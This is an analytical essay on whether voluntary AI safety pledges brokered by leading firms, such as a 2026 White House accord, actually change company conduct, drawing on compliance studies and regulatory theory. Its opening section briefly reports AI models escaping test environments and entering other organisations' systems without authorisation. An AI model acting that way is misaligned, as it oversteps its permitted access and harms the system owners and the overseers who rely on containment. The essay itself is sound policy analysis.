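# Whether governments gain compliance from voluntary AI safety pledges brokered by leading firms and industry bodies

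## The White House accord of 2026 and the case for working through leading firms

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary AI safety agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to run safety controls on their most advanced models, and to have auditors and a committee of their own directors check that the controls work. No law requires them to do so. "Super intelligence" usually means a machine that outthinks every human, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that in the accord it is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

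Governments have obtained similar promises before. In July 2023, the Biden White House announced that seven developers, including Amazon and Microsoft, had promised to test their models before release and share what they learned about the risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, again including Amazon and Microsoft, promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would treat as intolerable and how they would avoid them.

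A government that wants a voluntary AI safety pledge can write the text and ask each company to sign it, or it can let a respected company or an industry body draft the text, vouch for it and collect the signatures. The accord seems to have come about in the second way, so it is a good example for examining whether that approach gets more compliance than a direct request would. The companies involved are also fierce competitors, so it matters whether one company's endorsement still influences its rivals when keeping the pledge starts to harm their business.

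### How the accord came about

The accord followed a series of disclosures about AI models entering computer systems without authorisation. Anthropic had reported four such cases, in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. Some chief executives had begun calling for the industry to slow down.

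In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said that he had urged a White House meeting for weeks. Congress had not acted by itself, he explained, because agreement there had been "elusive" and much of its earlier work was obsolete. A House task force had published its principles in December 2024 after almost a year of work, and a Senate group had produced 31 pages in May of that year, but the leading laboratories had since moved far ahead. Johnson added that agreement within the industry had also been hard to reach. A leading company might be able to overcome that difficulty where a legislator could not.

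Accounts of what happened between Johnson's urging and the signing rely mostly on unnamed sources. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, written for the news site Semafor, traced the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign*, reconstructed the sequence from Gold's story and one in Politico. The idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump, a White House lunch on 29 September. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support for it among the guests, who numbered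 31 according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*.

Gold got this account from one source familiar with the matter, and two others confirmed it. Politico's reporters cited five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Only two of those five said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text before the lunch, so the evidence that the government helped draft it is weaker than the evidence that Zuckerberg did. Some people may have talked to both outlets, so there may be fewer than eight separate sources. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The story is probably right in outline, since two newsrooms published it within a day of the signing, but it is less certain than the text or the list of signatories, which Trump posted on Truth Social that night.

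Zuckerberg's public remark is consistent with this account but does not confirm it. He told reporters outside the White House that the accord was "a start" and something "that the whole industry could come to".

### What the companies promised

The text of the accord fills one page and the signatures another. Its full title, which Johnson read out to reporters, continues "A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities", and some commentators use only that second half. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models at any given time. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the fullest account of the accord's four commitments, which the drafters arranged in layers, each checking the ones beneath it.

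Internal controls form the bottom layer. The company monitors what a model can do and how well it is aligned, meaning how far it acts as its developers intend, both during training and after release. The controls should cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, a clause plainly written in response to the summer's incidents. An internal team checks that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any faults the team finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator then separately assesses whether the controls work. At the top, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team, the external auditor and the staff who run the controls, and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

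All four layers concern checking. In Mascellino's account, none of them sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model, a threshold the Seoul signatories had promised to set for themselves. A company could therefore honour the accord in full and still release a model its auditor disapproved of, as long as the controls worked as the company had designed them and the directors had read the report.

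The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and good practice. They accepted that turning the four measures into law might eventually make sense, and committed to them in the meantime. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this reference to future law vague.

Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. In *Read the deal*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) quote him praising "tremendous self-policing" in the industry and promising, on the same day, never to stifle the technology's growth.

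Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Trump said he had signed too, "as president", and likened the document to a constitution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Those closest to the accord disagreed from the first day about how much it had achieved. Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, called it only a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks thought the job was done. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard set by the industry itself, but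 found that it left open other questions about governing frontier AI.

Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest companies represented at the lunch, did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended. Both companies had signed pledges in 2023 and 2024, so a dislike of pledges as such is very unlikely to be the reason.

The September text contained no dates, which came later through a task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. On 3 December the task force met the six companies to discuss how they would carry out the accord, and the White House published a list of deadlines that evening. *AI labs agree to hire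 external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) sets out five of these deadlines, which match the four layers as follows.

| Layer in the September text | Step promised in December | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for the technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
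| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates rest on an official statement and not on anonymous sources. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes its wording, which is firmer in some places than in others. The companies agreed to "form" a team and "hire" an auditor, but they only "will aim to" have the board committee meet. Stan adds that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work. So by New Year's Day anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor, while the question of what the auditor found has no date attached. (The December statement lists SpaceX where the September reports list xAI; Musk runs both.)

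### Pledges, signatories and intermediaries

Each of the six companies has made a *pledge*, meaning a firm's public promise to a government that no statute requires and that carries no penalty of its own. A company that breaks a pledge may still suffer for it, for instance if customers leave or Congress passes a law in response, but the pledge itself contains no fine and gives no regulator the power to impose one. A *signatory* is a firm that has signed a pledge.

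*Compliance* means doing what was pledged, and people often confuse it with signing. All six companies signed on 29 September, but signing did not fulfil the promise to hire an auditor, and a company that already employed one may have complied before it signed. The difference is easy to overlook because a government can announce signatures on the day, whereas compliance shows up months later and often inside the company. Compliance also depends on the pledge's wording. There is little room to dispute whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, but much more to dispute whether its controls operate "as intended", because the company decides what it intends.

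An *industry intermediary* is a leading firm, a trade association or a joint industry body that stands between a government and the firms it wants to influence. If the unnamed sources are right, Zuckerberg and Huang filled this role in the accord, with Zuckerberg writing the text and Huang supplying the support. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, competes with four of the other companies that signed it. On 4 December 2026 LaCasse reported, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had signed ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted those principles. It is a different kind of intermediary because it sells no AI models and competes with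 none of the signatories.

An industry intermediary offers *standing*, the respect, market position or control of supplies that makes other firms in its sector listen to it. A firm can have one of these without the others. Nvidia makes the processors on which much of the industry trains its models, so a company waiting for its next delivery has a reason to take Huang's call whether or not it admires his views on safety. By contrast, a firm can earn respect by behaving well and lose it by behaving badly.

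*Endorsement* means a firm or industry body publicly using its standing to back a pledge, in order to bring others in. Huang's appearance beside Trump after the lunch, when he told reporters that the developers were "moving together as one", fits this definition. His reported canvassing beforehand strictly does not, because it took place in private. The difference affects what a government can learn from a pledge. Outsiders can see a public endorsement and later ask the endorser to account for it, but they seldom find out what one chief executive said to another on the telephone.

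### Five claims behind the route

Trump gave reporters one reason for a government to go through an intermediary. In remarks quoted by Duball, he said that frontier models are very complex and that it is hard for an outsider to "get into" them. Johnson's account of Congress falling behind the laboratories supports his point. Companies know what their models do and which controls are workable, and they may take a demand more seriously from someone who must also meet it. The industry can also draft a text within days, whereas the congressional groups of 2024 took months to produce principles that soon went out of date.

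These are reasons for expecting a quick and workable text. The conclusion that the route yields more compliance needs a longer argument, which comes apart into five claims:

1. The intermediary passes on the government's demand and not a demand of its own.
2. The intermediary's standing brings signatures that a direct request would not.
3. Signing changes what a firm does.
4. Others notice when a signatory breaks the pledge, and the breach costs it something.
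5. That cost outweighs what the firm gains over its rivals by breaking the pledge.

The claim about passing on the demand comes first because compliance with the wrong text achieves little. Suppose a government wants models to stay out of other people's computers, but the industry's text obliges each company to check its own controls. Every signatory could comply fully while the break-ins continued. Judging how much an intermediary has changed a demand requires knowing the original demand, which was not easy to establish in September 2026. Johnson wanted the companies to ensure the safety of their products. Trump wanted to lead China and opposed new restrictions. Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown, while a first draft from Amodei might well have addressed the pace of development.

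Whether standing brings extra signatures depends on how many companies would have signed the same page if an official had handed it out and Huang had said nothing. The six signatures alone are not enough to tell, because President Trump's lunch invitation and Huang's canvassing reached the same people in the same week. Johnson told reporters that Trump was the only person on the planet who could have assembled the group.

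The claim that signing changes conduct also requires a comparison, between what a firm does after signing and what it would have done anyway. A company that already has an internal safety team, an outside evaluator and a committee of directors can keep most of the accord by carrying on as before, and the pledge would not have caused that compliance.

The fourth claim holds only if someone notices a breach and the company then faces consequences for it. A monitoring system that has stopped working is harder to notice than a failure to hire an auditor, and the reports that would reveal the fault go to the company's own directors. Customers, investors, other signatories and the government could each penalize a company for a breach, but the accord doesn't require any of them to do so.

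A little arithmetic makes the fifth claim exact. Write *g* for what a firm gains over its rivals by breaking the pledge, *p* for the probability that others notice, and *c* for the cost to the firm if they do. A firm that looks only to its own interest keeps the pledge when

*p* × *c* > *g*.

If outsiders catch one breach in four, the loss from being caught has to be more than four times the gain to deter a breach. The gain also changes over time. Skipping a month of checks gains a company little when it has a comfortable lead, but perhaps a great deal when it expects a rival's release within a week. A pledge can therefore hold for a year and then fail under competitive pressure, when it matters.

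Only the claims about the demand and about standing are specific to intermediaries. The claims about conduct, detection and cost apply to any pledge, including one a government gathers itself. People can therefore oppose working through leading firms for unrelated reasons. Someone who thinks all voluntary promises are empty need not dispute Huang's influence, and someone who thinks companies generally keep their word may still want the government to draft the pledges itself.

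The case needs all five claims. If the intermediary substitutes its own demand, the government gets compliance with something it did not ask for. If the intermediary's standing brings no extra signatures, the government could have done as well by asking firms directly. If signing does not change what firms do, the signatures do not produce compliance. If nobody notices or minds a breach, a firm has no outside reason to keep its word, and if it would gain more than it lost by breaking its word, it has a reason to do so. Some firms may keep promises out of conviction even when no one is watching, but a firm with that much conviction would probably have taken the same precautions without a pledge, in which case signing did not change its conduct.

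The argument depends on five claims all being true, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance.

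## What counts as keeping a pledge, and how AI firms have scored

Researchers have checked company by company whether firms kept two sets of AI pledges, the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Their results help test whether signing changes what a firm does, but less directly than one might think from the percentages, because people use "keeping a pledge" to mean several different things.

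### Signing, formal steps, conduct and additional effect

Suppose a developer signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and some months later published the safety framework it had promised. Publishing the framework is a formal step, meaning a document, an appointment or a meeting that outsiders can tick off a list. The company's conduct also changes if a test shows that one of its models is close to a limit in the framework and it holds the model back for two months, which it would not have done a year earlier. But it might have held the model back without the pledge, because its lawyers were nervous or a large customer had asked for evidence of safety. The delay is part of the pledge's *additional effect*, the signatory's conduct that would not have occurred without the pledge, only if neither the lawyers nor the customer would have caused it.

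Depending on what a company promised, compliance can mean taking a formal step, such as publishing a framework, or behaving in a certain way, such as not releasing models that exceed the company's own limits. The Seoul signatories made both of these promises. Most of the steps that the 2026 accord's signatories agreed to take by January are formal.

Some assessors try to distinguish publishing a framework from implementing it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, sends them a questionnaire. In its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a company that has published a framework can answer that it is still implementing it or that it has "substantially implemented" it. Companies choose their own answers, so even the second is only a claim about their conduct.

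### A worked example

Researchers cannot observe how a firm that signed a pledge would have behaved had it not signed, so they usually compare signatories with similar firms that did not sign. For example, they might compare ten firms that signed a pledge to publish safety reports with ten similar firms that did not.

| | Publishing before the pledge | Publishing after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
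| Ten signatories | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Ten similar non-signatories | 5 | 7 | +2 |

Eight of the ten signatories do what they promised, so compliance is 80%. Five of them were publishing already, though, which leaves three whose conduct changed. Two non-signatories also started to publish with no pledge to prompt them, perhaps because customers had begun to ask for reports. If the signatories would have followed the same trend, two of their three new publishers would have appeared anyway. The additional effect is

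(8 − 5) − (7 − 5) = 1,

or one firm in ten. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

A pledge can have high compliance and no effect. If eight non-signatories had ended up publishing, compliance would still be 80%, but the additional effect would be zero. A harder pledge could have lower compliance and a larger effect. If it got three signatories out of ten to do something no firm had done before, and no non-signatory did it, compliance would be only 30%, but the pledge would have achieved three times as much as the one in the table.

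The calculation assumes that, without the pledge, the signatories would have changed as much as the other firms did. Firms that already planned to publish have more reason to sign, and if many of them did, the calculation wrongly counts their planned publishing as an effect of the pledge. Non-signatories may also start publishing because the signatories do, in which case the estimated effect of one firm in ten is too low. With ten firms in each group, a single company that changed its mind for reasons unrelated to the pledge could account for the whole result.

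### Clauses that are hard to break

Compliance is easier to measure than additional effect, but measuring it still requires a promise specific enough that a breach would be clear. Many of the promises in the AI pledges are too vague for that. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of that year's commitments, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a product. A company could satisfy that wording by giving the team a veto over releases, a larger budget or a seat in a weekly meeting.

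The clause on scope causes more trouble, because it decides which models the other promises cover. Where the 2023 text mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models of the day. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the date of a company's next release. In 2025, OpenAI published no technical safety report for its new model GPT-4.1. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the company argued GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. That argument works only if "current" means the release date, since under the July 2023 reading any model stronger than GPT-4 needs a report. Under the release-date reading, any company whose new model is second best could use the same argument.

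When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the clause to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Under the old wording, a company well behind the leaders could have signed without having any model in scope. The change did not bring GPT-4.1 into scope, because it was weaker than models OpenAI already had.

The Seoul text is firmer in places. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep the model's risks below set thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its government "as appropriate", and could set them so high that it never has to stop developing or deploying a model.

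The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges whether the exception applies, and an outsider would need to see the withheld information to check that judgment. Companies must also explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models. A company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so but would breach the clause by saying nothing, so the clause is one of the easier ones to enforce despite its loose wording.

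A clear promise can also leave out an important decision. The White House signatories promised to red-team their models, which means attacking their own models to find weaknesses. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not specify how the results should affect the decision to release. A company could therefore find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promise to test.

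### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

The most thorough attempt to score compliance is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They covered all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined a year after the others. The commitments number eight:

1. red-teaming,
2. sharing information about risks,
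3. securing model weights,
4. rewarding outsiders who report faults,
5. marking AI-generated audio and images,
6. reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do,
7. research on risks to society,
8. using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model.

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the White House text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool for evidence in what the companies had published up to 31 December 2024, and did not count leaks, press reports or outside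 analyses. A company got a point for each indicator its documents showed it met, and nothing if they did not show this or if the search found no document.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%). About half of the final answers were yes, so two people answering at random would have agreed on roughly half the pairs. The scores for single indicators are therefore fairly uncertain, and the averages over 30 indicators are less so. The researchers named the commitments' ambiguous wording as a main cause of the disagreements.

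The average company scored 52% according to the abstract on the publisher's page by Wang and colleagues, and 53.3% according to the results in the paper. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 indicators out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Companies that signed earlier did better:

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
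| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

Apple had only about five months between signing and scoring, so its result is weak evidence. The other two groups each had more than 15 months, so the July 2023 companies' two-month head start is unlikely to explain the 24-point gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that those companies' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap reflects which companies the White House approached first more than any effect of the pledge.

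Securing model weights was the worst-kept commitment, with an average score of 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Google and Amazon each met one, and the other 11 of the 16 companies met none. The results section gives an average of 22.9% because a table there lists Palantir with all three points, but in the text Palantir scored zero, which makes the average 17%. Some of the 11 barely develop their own models, and the researchers doubt that the commitment made sense for them.

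The best-kept commitment, on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaged 92.2%, but that figure is inflated because companies that made no such models automatically got all four points. Anthropic was one of them. Without those four indicators, its total score would have been 20 out of 26 (77%) instead of 24 out of 30 (80%).

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of the companies founded in July 2023, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Working through an industry body may have helped them, since the Forum has published technical reports meant to help companies carry out such commitments. But its members are also among the largest AI developers, with the most staff to write policies and the most public attention. Membership also counted directly towards the score, because the researchers accepted it as evidence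 for two of the 30 indicators, both on sharing information. Those two indicators could account for up to about 7 points of the 34-point gap.

### What a zero means

Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company could guard its model weights well and still score zero if it told nobody. Adobe disclosed that it red-teamed its image generator internally, but it got no point because it did not make clear which risks the tests covered.

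Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may have complied without leaving public evidence, and that a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about security. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies publicised these promises widely and had spoken in favour of transparency. Using only the companies' own documents also lets each company control its score. They add that at least one company disclosed something on each indicator for weight security, so the others could probably say more without endangering themselves.

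This is a good defence of the method as a test of accountability, but the scores still don't measure conduct. The 17% for weight security means that the public had evidence for about a sixth of what the companies had promised. Actual security could have been much better, or it could have been worse, since the researchers credited companies for published descriptions of practices that no outsider had inspected. The researchers also rewarded steps in the right direction even when a company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

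Other assessors have read the same commitments differently. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a check one year after the signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. He said the promise on "bug bounties", payments to outsiders who report faults, was so vague that even a bounty excluding many faults in the models themselves "arguably complies". He still counted OpenAI's bounty as a failure because it left out problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, using evidence from up to five months later, gave OpenAI full marks on that commitment, while the average company scored 34.4%. OpenAI may have improved its programme in the meantime, but it's just as possible that the assessors applied different standards, which the wording allows.

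### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. The frameworks had to focus on severe risks and were due by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) joined the original sixteen on 7 February, only days before the deadline.

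METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which companies have published frameworks. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. These were 60% of the twenty signatories, made up of ten of the original sixteen and two of the four that joined later.

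By METR's count, eight firms had not published a framework for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu as having published none. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either. A more generous count would include both, bringing the share of firms with a framework to 70%. METR did count xAI, although its framework was at first only a draft.

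METR still named the same twelve companies in its December 2025 update. The latest count, in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a June 2026 conference, is that eight of the twenty signatories had still not kept the promise, including all three Chinese ones. So the companies that published did so by about the deadline, and the rest had still not published more than a year later.

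The pledge did not bring about all of the 60%, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes the Seoul commitments as drawing inspiration from those frameworks. In its announcement, the British government asked for frameworks only from companies that did not already have one. The pledge could therefore have led at most nine companies, or 45% of the signatories, to publish for the first time.

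The timing suggests that the pledge prompted some companies to publish their frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the frameworks from at least twelve companies appeared in 2025. If these are the same twelve that METR had counted by March, then more than half came out within about three months, around the date the companies had agreed to. That would be surprising without a common deadline. But a deadline can also bring forward a document that a company was going to write anyway, so the timing is stronger evidence that the pledge affected when the frameworks appeared than that it caused companies to write them.

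A published framework may also contain very little. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a May 2024 commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that people might not notice if a company published a "basically meaningless" policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. The grades were low, and much of the wording was too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept to it. A company can therefore meet a vague promise by publishing a vague framework, and nobody can check its conduct against either. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks later, and several leading ones have.

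Firms' overall safety grades are only loosely related to whether they have published a framework. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Mistral, which has published no framework, came last, but xAI also received a failing grade despite having published one.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company broke the Seoul commitments concerns Google's release of a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) reported the omission on 9 April and noted that Google had not said whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release. A longer report seems to have followed in late June.

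In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter published by PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt advanced AI development. Nolan reported that they called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They also objected to the card's lack of detail and to Google's refusal to confirm whether Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that the Institute and other outside testers had examined its models, including Gemini 2.5. Google told TIME that it had given the Institute the model only after the March release.

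Whether this was a breach depends on how one reads the pledge. The Seoul signatories promised to report publicly on what their models can do, but they set no date for the reports. They also did not define deployment, so a company can argue that a preview is not yet a deployment. The letter asked Google to close both gaps by defining deployment as the moment when the public can use a model and by committing to a fixed timetable for its reports.

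Testing before release is a similar case. The signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and to consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments "as appropriate". Google's home government is American, so giving the model to the British institute late was not clearly a violation. The complaint is strongest on the clause that requires firms to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part. Google did not explain this for months, even when reporters asked. By the end of August, five months after the release, it had named the Institute as one of its testers, which partly met the clause.

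Nolan notes that Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism. Reporters could spot all of these lapses within days because the missing item was a public document.

### The missing comparison group

The Wang study and the Seoul counts cover only companies that signed, so neither can show how much of the signatories' conduct the pledges caused. In the worked example's table, both supply the number of signatories complying after the pledge. For the Seoul frameworks, the number complying before it is also known to be three. Studies of voluntary pollution schemes do have comparison groups.

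Some of the compliance that Wang and colleagues scored may have occurred without the pledge. All 16 companies reported on the capabilities of their models, which the researchers attribute to market forces, since companies that want customers tell them what their products can do. The researchers' automated search also covered company actions from the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures, so work that predated the pledge could earn points. That is reasonable in a study of compliance, but it makes the scores less useful as evidence that the pledge had any effect. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to show whether the pledge changed what they did.

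It is hard to find a comparison group because so few large developers stayed out. The Future of Life Institute ranked Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign at Seoul, above xAI and Mistral, which did. But Zhang and colleagues report that Alibaba and DeepSeek, the other prominent non-signatory in the ranking, were among seventeen Chinese companies that signed a similar pledge at home in December 2024, so the ranking doesn't show that signing makes no difference. A ranking from a single year also can't show whether a company improved after it signed, and low-ranked signatories might have been worse still without the pledge.

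Since 1 January 2026, a Californian law, SB 53, has required every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it. An American company that publishes or updates one now may therefore be keeping the promise it made at Seoul, obeying the law, or both.

The White House accord offers a small opportunity to do better until its first deadlines pass. Someone could record now which of the six signatories already have an internal safety team and an outside auditor, do the same for Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, and check again in January. The comparison would be rough because it covers only six signatories and two non-signatories, and Microsoft has since signed the Dumfries House Principles. But it would show how many companies in each group had these measures before the pledge, which nobody can reliably reconstruct once the companies start announcing what they have done.

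## What an industry intermediary does, and whose aims it serves

Officials can at least make sure that their demand is in a pledge if they write it themselves. A firm or industry body that writes the text has other aims, and how much of the demand it keeps depends largely on how badly the government needs that intermediary.

### Regulator, intermediary and target

People usually picture regulation as a relationship between a regulator that makes a rule and a target that has to follow it. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, put a third party between them:

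regulator → intermediary → target

In this model, an intermediary is anyone who acts alongside a regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what a target does. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has a limited number of inspectors for imported food, so it relies on independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who check the imports. The model covers voluntary standards as well as laws, so it applies to a pledge.

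A regulator turns to an intermediary for something it lacks or could supply only at greater cost. Abbott and colleagues sort these things into four groups:

- *Expertise* is specialist knowledge of the rules and of how the targets work.
- *Operational capacity* covers practical jobs such as monitoring and advice. It includes access, since an intermediary can often reach targets that an official cannot.
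- *Independence* makes an intermediary's judgment of a target credible.
- *Legitimacy* means that the targets or the public accept the intermediary in a role more readily than they would accept the regulator.

If the reports about its drafting are right, the 2026 accord fits the model as follows:

White House → Zuckerberg and Huang → Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI

Meta and Nvidia were both intermediaries and targets, because their chief executives passed on the demand and also had to meet it. That limited what the two men could contribute. They had expertise and probably some legitimacy, since a demand is easier to accept from someone who will share the burden. Their access added less, because the president had already invited the same executives to lunch. They were not independent of the targets, and it is hard to imagine OpenAI letting Meta's staff inspect an unreleased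 model. The accord gives that job to another intermediary, the external auditor.

Abbott and colleagues concentrate on intermediaries who interpret, monitor or enforce a rule after a regulator has adopted it. Zuckerberg reportedly got involved before there was a rule, which gave him much more influence, because someone drafting rules can leave out one he dislikes, while an inspector who enforces a rule badly may be noticed.

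Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress in *Enriching the RIT framework* (regulator, intermediary, target) that it also matters who picks the intermediary. Governments often search for a suitable body or create one, whereas Zuckerberg seems to have volunteered. Volunteers are likely to be keen and quick, but the people most likely to volunteer to write a rule are those with the strongest interest in its content.

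### Four kinds of intermediary

The industry intermediaries in AI pledges have been leading firms, trade associations and joint bodies. An outside auditor is also an intermediary, but it is usually from a different industry than the companies it checks.

| Kind | Example | What it supplies best | Tie to the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading firm | Meta and Nvidia in the 2026 accord | Expertise and influence over other firms | It is one of them |
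| Trade association | China's AI Industry Alliance | Reach across a whole sector | It represents them |
| Joint body | Frontier Model Forum | Shared technical work | They fund and govern it |
| Outside auditor | The evaluator each accord signatory must hire | Monitoring and independent judgment | They usually pay it |

A leading firm can act fastest because one chief executive can approve a draft in an afternoon. But the firms it is trying to persuade know that it competes with them.

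A trade association has no products of its own to favour. Abbott and colleagues point out that it may develop interests somewhat different from any single member's, because it acts for the whole industry. It also has to keep its members, so the text it drafts will tend towards what the more reluctant ones can accept.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a joint industry body, days after making their 2023 pledge to the Biden White House. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum works on safety research and good practice for the most advanced models and helps its members share information about risks. It did not write the pledge, but its technical reports have turned loosely worded rules into something a firm can follow, which Abbott and colleagues regard as an intermediary's typical work.

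The choice of intermediary can change who signs. Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest companies that stayed out of the 2026 accord, belong to the Forum. Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but were not among the Forum's six members at the end of 2024. If the White House had asked the Forum to draft the accord, Microsoft and Amazon would have been involved from the start, but the text might have taken much longer because six companies would have had to agree on it.

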